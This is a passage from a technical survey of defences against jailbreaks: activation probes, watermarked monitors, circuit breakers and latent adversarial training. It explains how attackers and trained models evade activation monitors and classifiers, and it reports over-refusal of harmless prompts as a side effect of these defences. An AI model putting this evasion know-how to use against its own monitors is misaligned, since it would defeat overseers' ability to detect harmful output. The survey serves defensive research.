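A linear probe's score depends on one direction in activation space, w. If activations have 4,000 entries, they can change along the 3,999 directions perpendicular to w without affecting the score. Suppose that w has length 1, a typical activation has length 100 and a harmful request scores 4 above the threshold. A shift directly opposite w needs a length of only 4, or 4% of the activation's length, to hide the request. A shift in a random direction typically has only about 1/63 (1/√4,000) of its length along w, so it would have to be about 250 long, or two and a half times the activation's length. Real disguises do not shift activations at random, but the example suggests how a probe could withstand many disguises made without regard to it and still fail against an attacker who targets its direction.

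Attackers can change a model's activations only through the text they write, so they also need wording that produces the right shift and still gets a useful answer. Such wording may exist because many different internal states can lead to the same harmful reply, and a probe flags few of them. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) found that attackers could evade a wide range of activation monitors, although probes that read several layers or the model's reply were harder to evade. *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) found that a model can learn to evade probes, including probes not used in its training.

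Text classifiers have the same basic weakness, since there are many ways to word a request and a fixed classifier will misjudge some of them. Attackers can find these wordings using only the classifier's verdicts. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026), two automated searches got past a classifier that judged each query separately, succeeding on 77% and 80% of harmful requests. Attackers can also download an open guard model and test prompts on their own computers, where the developer never sees the failed attempts. They cannot do this with a probe on a closed model, because they have no access to its activations.

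### A monitor with a secret key

Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker knows how a system works and lacks only the key. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to probes. An ordinary probe reads a direction that the model already uses, so anyone with the model can train a similar probe. Activation watermarking instead uses a secret key to pick a random direction w and fine-tunes the model to use it. For each token t of the reply, the monitor computes c_t, the cosine between the token's activation and w.

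Fine-tuning minimises the sum over tokens of

- KL_t − λ × r_t × c_t for harmful replies
- KL_t + λ × r_t × c_t for harmless ones.

The first term, KL_t, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have drifted from those of the original model, so it discourages changes in what the model writes. The second term pulls activations towards w when the reply is harmful and pushes them away otherwise, and λ sets its strength. The weight r_t rises from 0 to 1 through the harmful part of a reply, because harm tends to become more explicit as the reply goes on.

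In use, the monitor averages c_t over the whole reply, again giving later tokens more weight, and flags the exchange if the result exceeds a threshold. If four tokens have cosines of 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.4 and weights of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the weighted average is 0.22, while the unweighted average is 0.15.

Aremu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the original model and the method and can query the deployed model without limit, but does not know the key and never sees the monitor's verdicts. This fits a monitor that flags replies silently, since blocking flagged replies would reveal the verdicts. The study does not test attackers who can see verdicts.

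The researchers compared the watermark on Qwen2.5 7B with two guard models and an ordinary probe trained on the same data as the watermark. The table gives the share of harmful replies each monitor missed, with thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate.

| Attack | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard | Ordinary probe | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encodings and altered spelling | 64% | 61% | 33% | 46% |
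| Nested stories | 85% | 77% | 86% | 67% |
| Translation | 66% | 39% | 62% | 34% |
| Automated search that ignores the monitor | 90% | 88% | 75% | 68% |
| The same search, adapted to the monitor | 85% | 79% | 93% | 37% |

On the adaptive attack, the watermark missed less than half as many harmful replies as the next-best monitor. But the search that ignored the monitor worked better against the watermark, getting 68% of harmful replies past it. If attackers use whichever search works better against each monitor, the watermark misses 68% and Qwen3Guard misses 88%, a gap of 20 percentage points instead of 42. The secret key explains why adapting did not help, but not why it made the attack so much less effective. The two searches may have produced different kinds of harmful reply.

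The adaptive test also gave the attacker a different substitute to practise on for each type of monitor. For the guard models, it was a smaller related model, although the guard models themselves are free to download. For the ordinary probe, it was a second probe trained separately, and the ordinary probe's miss rate rose from 75% to 93%. The attack on the probe requires the attacker to be able to read the model's activations, and Aremu and colleagues accept that closed models may already have some of the protection a key provides.

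A more determined attacker might look for prompts that work whatever the key is. When prompts had to get past four monitors with different keys, only 16 of 1,000 did, and 6 of those also got past a fifth. That 6-in-16 rate is about the same as for prompts built against a single key, so the extra work brought no clear benefit, although 16 prompts are too few to be sure.

The watermark protects a model only while the key stays secret. The fine-tuned weights probably have to stay secret too, because anyone with them could look for the direction that separates harmful from harmless replies. The developer must also alter the model, and this change lowered its scores by up to 2.2 percentage points across seven benchmarks.

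The first three rows of the table cover ordinary disguises. The ordinary probe did much better than either guard model on encodings, but worse than Qwen3Guard on stories and translations. Its weakness on stories matches Google DeepMind's results for narrative disguise. On translations, it missed more harmful requests than Qwen3Guard did, although its AUROC was slightly higher (0.95 compared with 0.92).

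### Refitting the monitor

*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) compares jailbreak detectors to antivirus software, which must keep up with new attacks. Probes suit this task because retraining them takes little data and computation. OmniGuard, for instance, needed fewer than five examples to learn a new format. *Latent Undertow* (2026) retrained a linear probe on prompts with typos, changed capitals and altered punctuation. The probe then caught between 93.8% and 98.0% of positive cases, depending on the type of change, at a 1% false positive rate.

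Refitting has worked less well against attacks aimed at the probe than against these changes, which were not aimed at it. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) examined a detector that reads one layer for each of two signals. The detector had stopped every attack of a certain type in earlier tests, but when attacks of that type were adapted to the detector, 46.2% succeeded on average. Recalibrating it with 10 to 50 examples did not fix this.

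Whether refitting a probe restores detection depends on the examples used. Lyons Keenan and colleagues refitted their probes on ordinary activations from the model that had learned to evade them, and the new probes still caught only about 15% of evasive cases. Training on labelled examples of the evasion restored detection. The developer therefore has to find some successful attacks first, but an attack that doesn't trigger the monitor may leave no evidence.

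### Several probes at once

According to *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), a detector that reads one fixed layer or direction is brittle because an attacker who knows how it works can shift the signal to parts of the network it does not read. If the detector reads more layers or directions, the attacker has to meet more conditions at once.

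Derya and Sunar built a detector on this idea. It measures how strongly a prompt's activations align with the refusal direction at several layers and tokens, then checks whether the resulting 15 numbers form an unusual combination. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the numbers normally vary together. Suppose the values at two layers have a correlation of 0.9. If both are one standard deviation above average, the distance is about 1.0. If one is a standard deviation above average and the other a standard deviation below, the distance is about 4.5, although neither value is unusual on its own.

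This detector had an AUROC of 0.99 against the attack that beat the single-layer detector. When the researchers attacked it with full knowledge of its design and the model's internals, their best attempt succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. They suggest that the attacker faces a conflict, because suppressing the refusal signal tends to disturb the usual pattern across layers. The defence depends on that conflict, which a stronger attack might avoid.

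Varying the type of probe may help too. In experiments by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, other types of probe mostly caught a model that had learned to evade one type. A detector for unusual activations caught 99.3% of the model's evasive replies, but a version of the model trained against that detector evaded it as well. The researchers doubt that either defence would work against a model that developed the ability to evade probes by itself.

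Adding probes does not always make a model harder to attack. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* attacked two probes on the same model together, and 75% of attempts succeeded, compared with 73% against the better probe alone. The study also combined six safeguards, including both probes. The results for each safeguard separately implied that 47% of attacks would succeed against the combination, but 57% did. A developer therefore has to attack the whole combination to measure how well it resists.

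### Limits on repeated attempts

Finding a way past a monitor usually takes many attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once 63% of the time with 1,000 attempts, but only 2% of the time with 20. Real attackers learn from earlier failures, so they need fewer attempts than this suggests, but limiting their attempts still makes the search harder.

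The simplest way to limit these attackers is to restrict each account. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, propose tracking each user's queries across conversations and blocking the user once enough evidence of misuse builds up. This also addresses harmful requests split into innocent-looking parts. In their tests on hard biology questions, GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly when asked directly and 50.6% when the attacker split the questions up. Activation monitors would not obviously help, since the parts mostly resembled harmless questions in Llama 3 8B's activations too. But tracking users assumes that each one keeps a stable identity, and attackers can open new accounts.

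Sabolić and colleagues tested a defence that groups similar queries and judges each group as a whole. The defence cut the success rates of the two automated searches from 77% to 0% and from 80% to 9%, but attackers who adapted to the grouping succeeded up to 100% of the time. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* proposes a statistical test of whether a batch of prompts produces different activations from normal traffic. The test needs a reference sample that contains no attacks, and ordinary queries may heavily dilute the attack queries in a batch. Neither defence affects an attacker who searches offline with a copy of the monitor.

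### What a fair test needs

When attacks are fixed, a fair comparison can give both monitors the same prompts. An adaptive test cannot, because the prompt that beats a probe may not be the one that beats a text classifier. The attacker has to attack each monitor separately, under equal conditions:

- Both monitors guard the same model.
- Both flag the same share of harmless exchanges, including disguised ones.
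- The attacker has equal access to both and spends equal effort on each.
- Someone checks that the answers obtained are still useful.

Giving attackers equal access to both monitors is awkward because anyone can copy an open guard model but not a closed model's probe. A test could show attackers everything about both monitors or only their verdicts, and the ranking might differ. Attackers' effort can be measured in attempts, computation or time. Anthropic's reward programmes recorded vulnerabilities per query and the time taken to find one.

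For usefulness, Nikolić and colleagues define the jailbreak tax as

tax = (A₀ − A_J) / A₀,

where A₀ is the unrestricted model's accuracy and A_J its accuracy on the questions where the jailbreak worked. A disguise that passes the monitor 60% of the time with a tax of 90% preserves 6% of the model's usefulness to the attacker. One that passes 20% of the time with a tax of 5% preserves 19%, so it is the more dangerous of the two. The check has to be repeated for each new model, because the loss shrinks as models improve, as *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* found.

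No published test appears to meet all these conditions. The closest is *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, which attacked a guard model and a middle-layer probe on the same protected model, Vicuna 7B, and graded the answers. It used two attackers, an automated search and a language model that rewrote its own prompts. The two monitors caused refusals at the same rate on harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones.

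| Monitor | Harmless requests refused | Search succeeded | Rewriting succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 74% | 22% |
| Middle-layer probe | 26% | 73% | 21% |
| Guard model | 26% | 3% | 19% |

The guard model did far better than the other monitor against the search. Neither monitor made much difference against the rewriting attacker, even though it tried only about 24 prompts per request, compared with about 720 for the search. Testing with the search alone would have made the guard model look almost unbeatable.

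The test conditions differed somewhat between the probe and the guard model. The search checked every candidate prompt against the probe but only the most promising ones against the guard model, which took too much computation to run each time. The guard model also checked replies, while the probe checked only prompts. Vicuna 7B dates from 2023, and the probe was a simple linear one, so the result may not apply to the all-layer probes on current models.

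A second experiment, on Llama 2 7B, shows why such tests also need a run with no monitor. The probe blocked 48 of 100 attacked prompts, but without a monitor the attack had worked on only one of those 48 requests.

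## Changing the model's internal states with circuit breakers

A probe reads a model's activations without changing them, so another part of the system has to respond when it detects a problem. Circuit breakers are instead part of the model. Developers train the model so that when it begins to produce harmful content, its activations stop carrying usable information and the reply turns into nonsense. An attacker has no separate monitor to evade, but can still look for harmful content that the training did not cover.

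*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced circuit breakers as an alternative to refusal training. Refusal training leaves in place the internal states that produce harmful answers, so a jailbreak that gets past the refusal can still reach them. Circuit breakers are meant to change those states so that they no longer produce harmful answers.

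### Representation rerouting, step by step

The main version of the method, representation rerouting, uses two collections of text. The first contains harmful requests and answers, which the researchers generated with a language model that had no safety training. The second contains text that the model should keep handling as before. For Llama 3 8B, the second collection consisted of ordinary conversations, harmless prompts from XSTest and examples of the model refusing harmful requests.

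Llama 3 already refuses most harmful requests, so training text that includes the request may not produce the internal states the model has when it complies. The researchers therefore added harmful answers without the requests to the training data, which lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%.

Training uses two copies of the model. One is frozen, and the other has small sets of extra weights that training can adjust. Both copies process the same text, producing activations h in the frozen copy and h′ in the adjustable one. Zou and colleagues compared h and h′ at layers 10 and 20.

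For harmful text, the rerouting loss is

L_harm = max(0, cos(h, h′)), where cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (|h| |h′|).

Suppose the frozen copy's activation is (3, 4), which has length 5. The table shows the loss as training moves the other copy's activation away from it.

| Adjustable copy's activation | Cosine with (3, 4) | Rerouting loss |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 1 |
| (5, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
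| (0, −5) | −0.8 | 0 |

The loss reaches zero when the new activation is at right angles to the original, and pushing them further apart does not reduce it further. The loss does not specify where the new activation should point. Later layers learned to work with the original activations, so they usually produce nonsense from a rerouted one.

For harmless text, the loss is the distance between the two activations:

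L_keep = |h − h′|.

If a harmless activation moves from (1, 2) to (1, 2.5), this loss is 0.5. At step t of T, training minimises

α(1 − t/2T) × L_harm + α(t/2T) × L_keep,

where α is a constant. With Llama's setting of α = 10, the weights on the two losses start at 10 and 0 and end at 5 and 5. Halfway through they are 7.5 and 2.5, so a cosine of 0.6 and a distance of 0.5 would give a total loss of 5.75. The harmless term can start at zero because the two copies are identical at that point. As training changes the model, this term becomes more important.

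Training took 150 steps and about 20 minutes on one processor. Zou and colleagues also tried pushing harmful states towards random directions. Some versions failed to train. With one that worked on Llama, attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time on average, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss.

### Why a disguise might matter less

Representation rerouting targets the internal states in which a model produces harmful content. A cipher or a translation changes the prompt, but the attacker still wants a usable answer. If the model writes that answer in plain words, its internal states may be much the same as for an undisguised request. Zou and colleagues therefore describe the method as independent of the attack.

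This assumes that the disguised harm produces states resembling those in the training data. The assumption is less likely to hold when the answer is also disguised, for example with innocent names for dangerous chemicals. It could also fail for a kind of harm that the training data left out. When the researchers trained separate versions of Llama on six categories of harm, protection against the other categories depended largely on how similar they were to the training category. Training on cybercrime generalized less well to other categories than training on illegal activities in general.

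In one of their examples, a simple disguise delayed the circuit breaker. They made Mistral 7B continue an opening line of instructions for an illegal drug. When the drug's name was spelled normally, the activations changed while the model was still reading that line. When the name had hyphens between its letters, the activations changed only after the model had begun writing its own text.

Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, measured the effect of disguise more systematically. They took 159 harmful requests with answers, and made versions with random capital letters and versions in five other languages. For each version they computed

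(how far training moved the disguised text's activation) / (how far it moved the plain text's activation).

They kept the lowest ratio for each request and averaged these ratios across requests. If training moved the model's internal state for the plain text by 0.8 and for the least affected translation by 0.4, the ratio would be 0.5. For circuit breakers on Llama 3 8B, the average was 0.49 using cosine distance and 0.63 using ordinary distance.

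Disguise therefore weakened the rerouting considerably in the worst case. Rerouting would be stronger for typical disguised versions, since the measure keeps only the lowest ratio. The measure also does not show whether a partly rerouted state can still produce a useful answer, and the test included no ciphers.

### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested their models on ten kinds of harmful prompt and attack. Rerouting cut the average attack success rate from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B. Average scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed at 65.4% for Mistral and fell from 68.8% to 68.3% for Llama.

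Translating the requests into six languages was the test closest to surface obfuscation. Rerouting cut the success rate of translated requests from 34.1% to 7.3% on Mistral and from 19.3% to 3.5% on Llama. A Mistral model trained against an automated jailbreak search did slightly better on translations, at 4.7%, but much worse on average, at 31.7%. That model also lost more of its conversational ability, scoring 6.0 out of 10, compared with 7.5 for the rerouted model and 7.6 for the original.

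Rerouting also worked against attacks that did not rely on the wording of a prompt. In a model that accepts images, it cut the success rate of altered-image attacks from 91% to 14%. It also cut a Llama agent's compliance with harmful requests from 82% to 14% when the researchers forced the agent to begin its reply with a tool call.

Later tests with attacks adapted to circuit breakers found them considerably less robust than these early results suggested.

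### Rerouting compared with a harmfulness probe

The same paper compared rerouting with two probes trained on the same data, one linear and one a small neural network. Each probe read one layer at every token of the reply and stopped the reply if any token scored above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that each probe refused about as many of 500 harmless WildChat requests as the rerouted model did. The other figures in the table are attack success rates, so lower is better throughout.

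| | Mistral: linear probe | Mistral: neural probe | Mistral: rerouting | Llama: linear probe | Llama: neural probe | Llama: rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.4% | 6.2% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| Undisguised requests | 16.6% | 12.5% | 4.9% | 6.6% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 7.4% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Prompts rewritten by a language model | 27.5% | 26.2% | 17.5% | 8.3% | 6.2% | 2.1% |
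| Automated search for a suffix | 18.0% | 14.6% | 11.2% | 11.6% | 9.1% | 2.5% |
| Direct changes to the input vectors | 16.3% | 13.0% | 15.7% | 16.8% | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| Average attack success | 17.2% | 14.3% | 11.2% | 9.0% | 6.8% | 3.1% |

The paper gives an average of 19.0% for the linear probe on Mistral, but the probe's five results average 17.2%. Rerouting had the lowest average on both models, although the neural probe did better than rerouting on two of Mistral's five tests. The attackers did not know about the probes or try to evade them, which gave the probes an advantage.

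These probes were weak by later standards, since each read only one layer and a single high-scoring token could stop a reply. The results are good evidence that rerouting beat a simple probe in 2024, but weak evidence about how it compares with later probes such as Anthropic's, which reads all layers.

The false alarm rate was also high. Rerouting raised refusals of harmless requests by 1.4 percentage points on Mistral and 4 points on Llama. Anthropic set its later probe to flag only 0.1% of WildChat. A sample of 500 requests is too small to show whether circuit breakers could work at such a low false alarm rate.

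### Over-refusal and other side effects

Harmless requests about dangerous subjects can produce activations close to harmful ones, and rerouting may scramble both. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, found this problem when they retrained circuit breakers to resist attacks spread over several turns. Their fix adds a third loss,

L_separate = max(0, cos(r, b)),

where r is the adjustable copy's activation on a refusal and b is the frozen copy's activation on a borderline harmless exchange. Training moves most harmful states towards refusal states, so keeping refusals at right angles to borderline exchanges also separates the harmful states from them. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B. OR-Bench and PHTest contain harmless prompts that a model might mistake for harmful ones.

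| Training | ActorAttack succeeded | Crescendo succeeded | OR-Bench prompts refused | PHTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.5% | 34.0% | 8.0% | 13.7% |
| Refusal training | 19.5% | 8.0% | 22.0% | 57.3% |
| Circuit breakers | 16.5% | 10.0% | 36.0% | 52.0% |
| X-Boundary | 16.5% | 10.0% | 8.0% | 28.7% |

X-Boundary kept the protection of circuit breakers with far fewer refusals, though the resulting model still refused twice as many PHTest prompts as the original model. Refusal training caused a similar amount of over-refusal, so the problem is not limited to methods that change activations. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) found that circuit breakers caused less over-refusal on Llama 3 8B (16.5%) than latent adversarial training, a related method (28.5%).

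Some tests can miss a circuit-breaker model's tendency to refuse harmless prompts. In *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 8B that Zou and colleagues had released. It answered 85.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, about the same as the original model, but only 52.4% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, compared with 92% for the original. XSTest was part of the data used during training to preserve the model's normal behavior, so the XSTest result shows little about how the model handles unfamiliar questions.

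Yousefpour and colleagues also trained their own circuit-breaker model, which answered 89.2% of the WildJailbreak prompts. Its training data included material from WildJailbreak, so this test was less demanding for it too. The two results suggest that training preserves the harmless states best when the retained data contains similar prompts. A developer has to anticipate honest users' unusual questions as well as attackers' disguises.

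Yousefpour and colleagues proposed RepBend, which pushes harmful states away from their original positions without a fixed limit and draws them towards one another. They intended this to make the model refuse consistently instead of producing random text. RepBend lowered the average attack success rate on Llama 3 8B from 34% to 3.1%, compared with 8.6% for the circuit breakers they trained. The model's average score on eight tests of ability fell only from 67.1% to 65.9%.

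Simko and colleagues found much more damage. When they tested the released RepBend model, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 75.4% to 49.1%. Circuit breakers left it at 75.4%. GSM8K was one of the eight tests in the RepBend study, and a drop of 26 points on it would by itself have lowered the average by more than three points. The two groups therefore probably ran the test differently or used different versions of the model.

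Simko and colleagues also developed their own successor, which moves harmful states towards a common centre and keeps harmless states away from it. During training, a small added network changes the model's activations to draw out harmful answers, which gives the method harder cases to learn from. On the test of capital letters and translations, the method raised the cosine-distance ratio from 0.49 to 0.70. The trained model scored 74.9% on GSM8K.

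Broken replies also make it hard to measure how often attacks succeed, because a reply may begin by agreeing to a harmful request and then turn into nonsense. In one test of a version of their method, Simko and colleagues found that one automated judge scored attacks as successful on 66% of requests, while another did so on 12%. They attribute the gap to the first judge's tendency to score replies by their opening words.

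### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training also changes how a model responds to its internal states, but it aims for a refusal instead of nonsense. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, developed a targeted version with two alternating steps:

- Find a change δ to the prompt's activations, no longer than a limit ε, that makes a harmful answer as likely as possible.
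- Adjust the model so that it refuses even when δ is added.

The second step trains the model on a simulated jailbreak without anyone having to write one. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) explains that large changes can distort the model's internal states and small ones give it little to learn from, so the limit ε matters.

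Sheshadri and colleagues combined this training with refusal training and with training against similar attacks on the vectors that represent the input tokens. On Llama 3 8B, the combination lowered the success rate of attacks that supplied the opening of the reply from 48.8% to 6.8%. Refusal training alone lowered it to 13.5%, which is most of the drop. The combination also lowered accuracy on a broad test of knowledge from 63.8% to 61.3%.

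A simulated attack may cover only one kind of failure. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a method that learns many changes to the model's internal states together with four earlier methods that each trained against one change at a time. The researchers added each change at an early layer and recorded the average shift it caused at a later one. Their method searches for the set of changes whose shifts have the largest nuclear norm, which is larger when the shifts are long and point in different directions. Two shifts of length 3 have a nuclear norm of about 4.2 if they point the same way and 6 if they are at right angles.

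The results differed sharply between two kinds of disguise. The first two parts of the table give the average harmfulness of replies on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Original model | Four earlier methods | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Translated requests** | | | |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.8 | 5.6–6.4 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.0 | 4.1–4.6 | 3.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.5 | 9.9–11.3 | 6.2 |
| **Encrypted requests inside coding tasks** | | | |
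| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.3 | 18.9–20.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.3 | 18.7–19.2 | 8.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 25.9 | 21.4–22.8 | 8.9 |
| **Harmless OR-Bench prompts refused** | | | |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.6% | 15.4–21.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.0% | 27.4–38.4% | 19.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.2% | 3.3–4.7% | 4.2% |

The earlier methods generalized well to translation but barely reduced harm from encrypted code, which is further evidence that training on internal states does not automatically protect against every disguise. The new method did much better, and some of the changes it learned made the model answer in code or in other languages. In a separate test on Qwen, the 64 most dissimilar changes gave as much protection as all 512, which suggests that variety mattered more than number.

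All five methods made the models refuse more harmless prompts. The new method roughly doubled the rate of these refusals on Qwen and Llama, even though its training data included other prompts from OR-Bench. Chen and colleagues did not test circuit breakers, so the study does not show which approach works better on encrypted code.

### Patching the model or the monitor

The main practical objection to circuit breakers is that they are harder to maintain than a separate monitor. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues decided against building protection into the model because it could harm performance, make the system harder to patch and further complicate an already complex training process. A developer can retrain a separate monitor without changing the model, but patching a circuit breaker changes the model for every user.

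This objection holds even though the training run takes only 20 minutes, because most of the work would be checking the patched model. A change meant to block one disguise could affect how the model handles mathematics, coding or ordinary medical questions, and the dispute over RepBend's mathematics scores shows how easily a study can miss such damage. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), a comparison of jailbreak defences, also found that they can reduce task performance and increase over-refusal, with side effects that vary by type of defence.

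A monitor also gives the developer more control over mistakes than a circuit breaker, which has no threshold to adjust after training and cannot pass doubtful cases to a stronger classifier. If a toxicologist's legitimate question triggers the circuit breaker, the toxicologist may get nonsense with no explanation, and the developer may never learn of the error.

Circuit breakers have two practical advantages. They add no computation when the model is in use, and they remain in the weights when a developer releases the model publicly. Anyone who downloads an open model can choose not to run a separate monitor. Removing a circuit breaker takes more effort, but it is possible. Yousefpour and colleagues found that their similar method no longer protected the model after they fine-tuned it on harmful data.

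Developers can also combine circuit breakers with probes. Zou and colleagues suggest adding a probe that detects when a circuit breaker has been triggered, so that the system can stop the reply and tell the user why. This may be easy to detect, because rerouting changes the direction of activations and often makes them much longer. However, a probe trained on the original model would probably need retraining, because rerouting moves the harmful states it learned to recognise.
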